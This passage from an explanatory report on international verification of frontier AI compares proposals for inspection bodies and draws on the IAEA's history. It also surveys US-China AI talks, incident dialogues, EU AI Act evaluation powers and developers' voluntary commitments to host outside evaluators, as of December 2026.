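| Chennery and colleagues | Governments first, an international body later | Rivals may not trust each other's oversight |
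| Baker | International inspectors, starting with a limited system | The first version may miss hidden sites |
| Daley | A jointly governed secretariat | The leading country may not want to join |

Baker's gradual approach has the best historical support. The IAEA began with research reactors, extended its inspections to all declared nuclear facilities in a state, and gained wider powers to look for secret ones only after its failure in Iraq. Baker found that changes requiring approval by national parliaments took years longer than changes governments could adopt by majority vote. An early AI agreement should therefore let the inspectorate update its methods without a new treaty. The risk of a gradual approach is that governments will strengthen a weak system only after somebody has exploited it.

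Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are less prescriptive in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. They consider how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. They divide the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treat the three as complementary. The paper is meant to support dialogue, and they think that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and consultation with governments and industry.

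### What exists in December 2026

The United States and China have begun official talks on AI but have not agreed to verify anything. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts the talks among the most important results of the Trump-Xi summit in May. In September the American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios.

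IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes that the two governments also consult after an incident and review what happened. That could give them practice in asking each other for explanations, which is the first step in MIRI's procedure for disputes, but the proposal would not let anyone enter a data centre. Sheehan (2026) recommends a similarly modest approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*.

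Going further has some political support. In July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. In September, political leaders called for a body able to verify compliance.

Existing access rights mostly concern AI models. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. This gives the Commission power over companies that offer models in Europe, but no right to search for undeclared chips in another country.

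Anthropic committed in September to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators could learn more about a laboratory's work than a visiting inspector would. But both promises are voluntary, and neither gives a foreign government a right of access. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly argues that laws requiring developers to report on their own systems are not a substitute for external verification.
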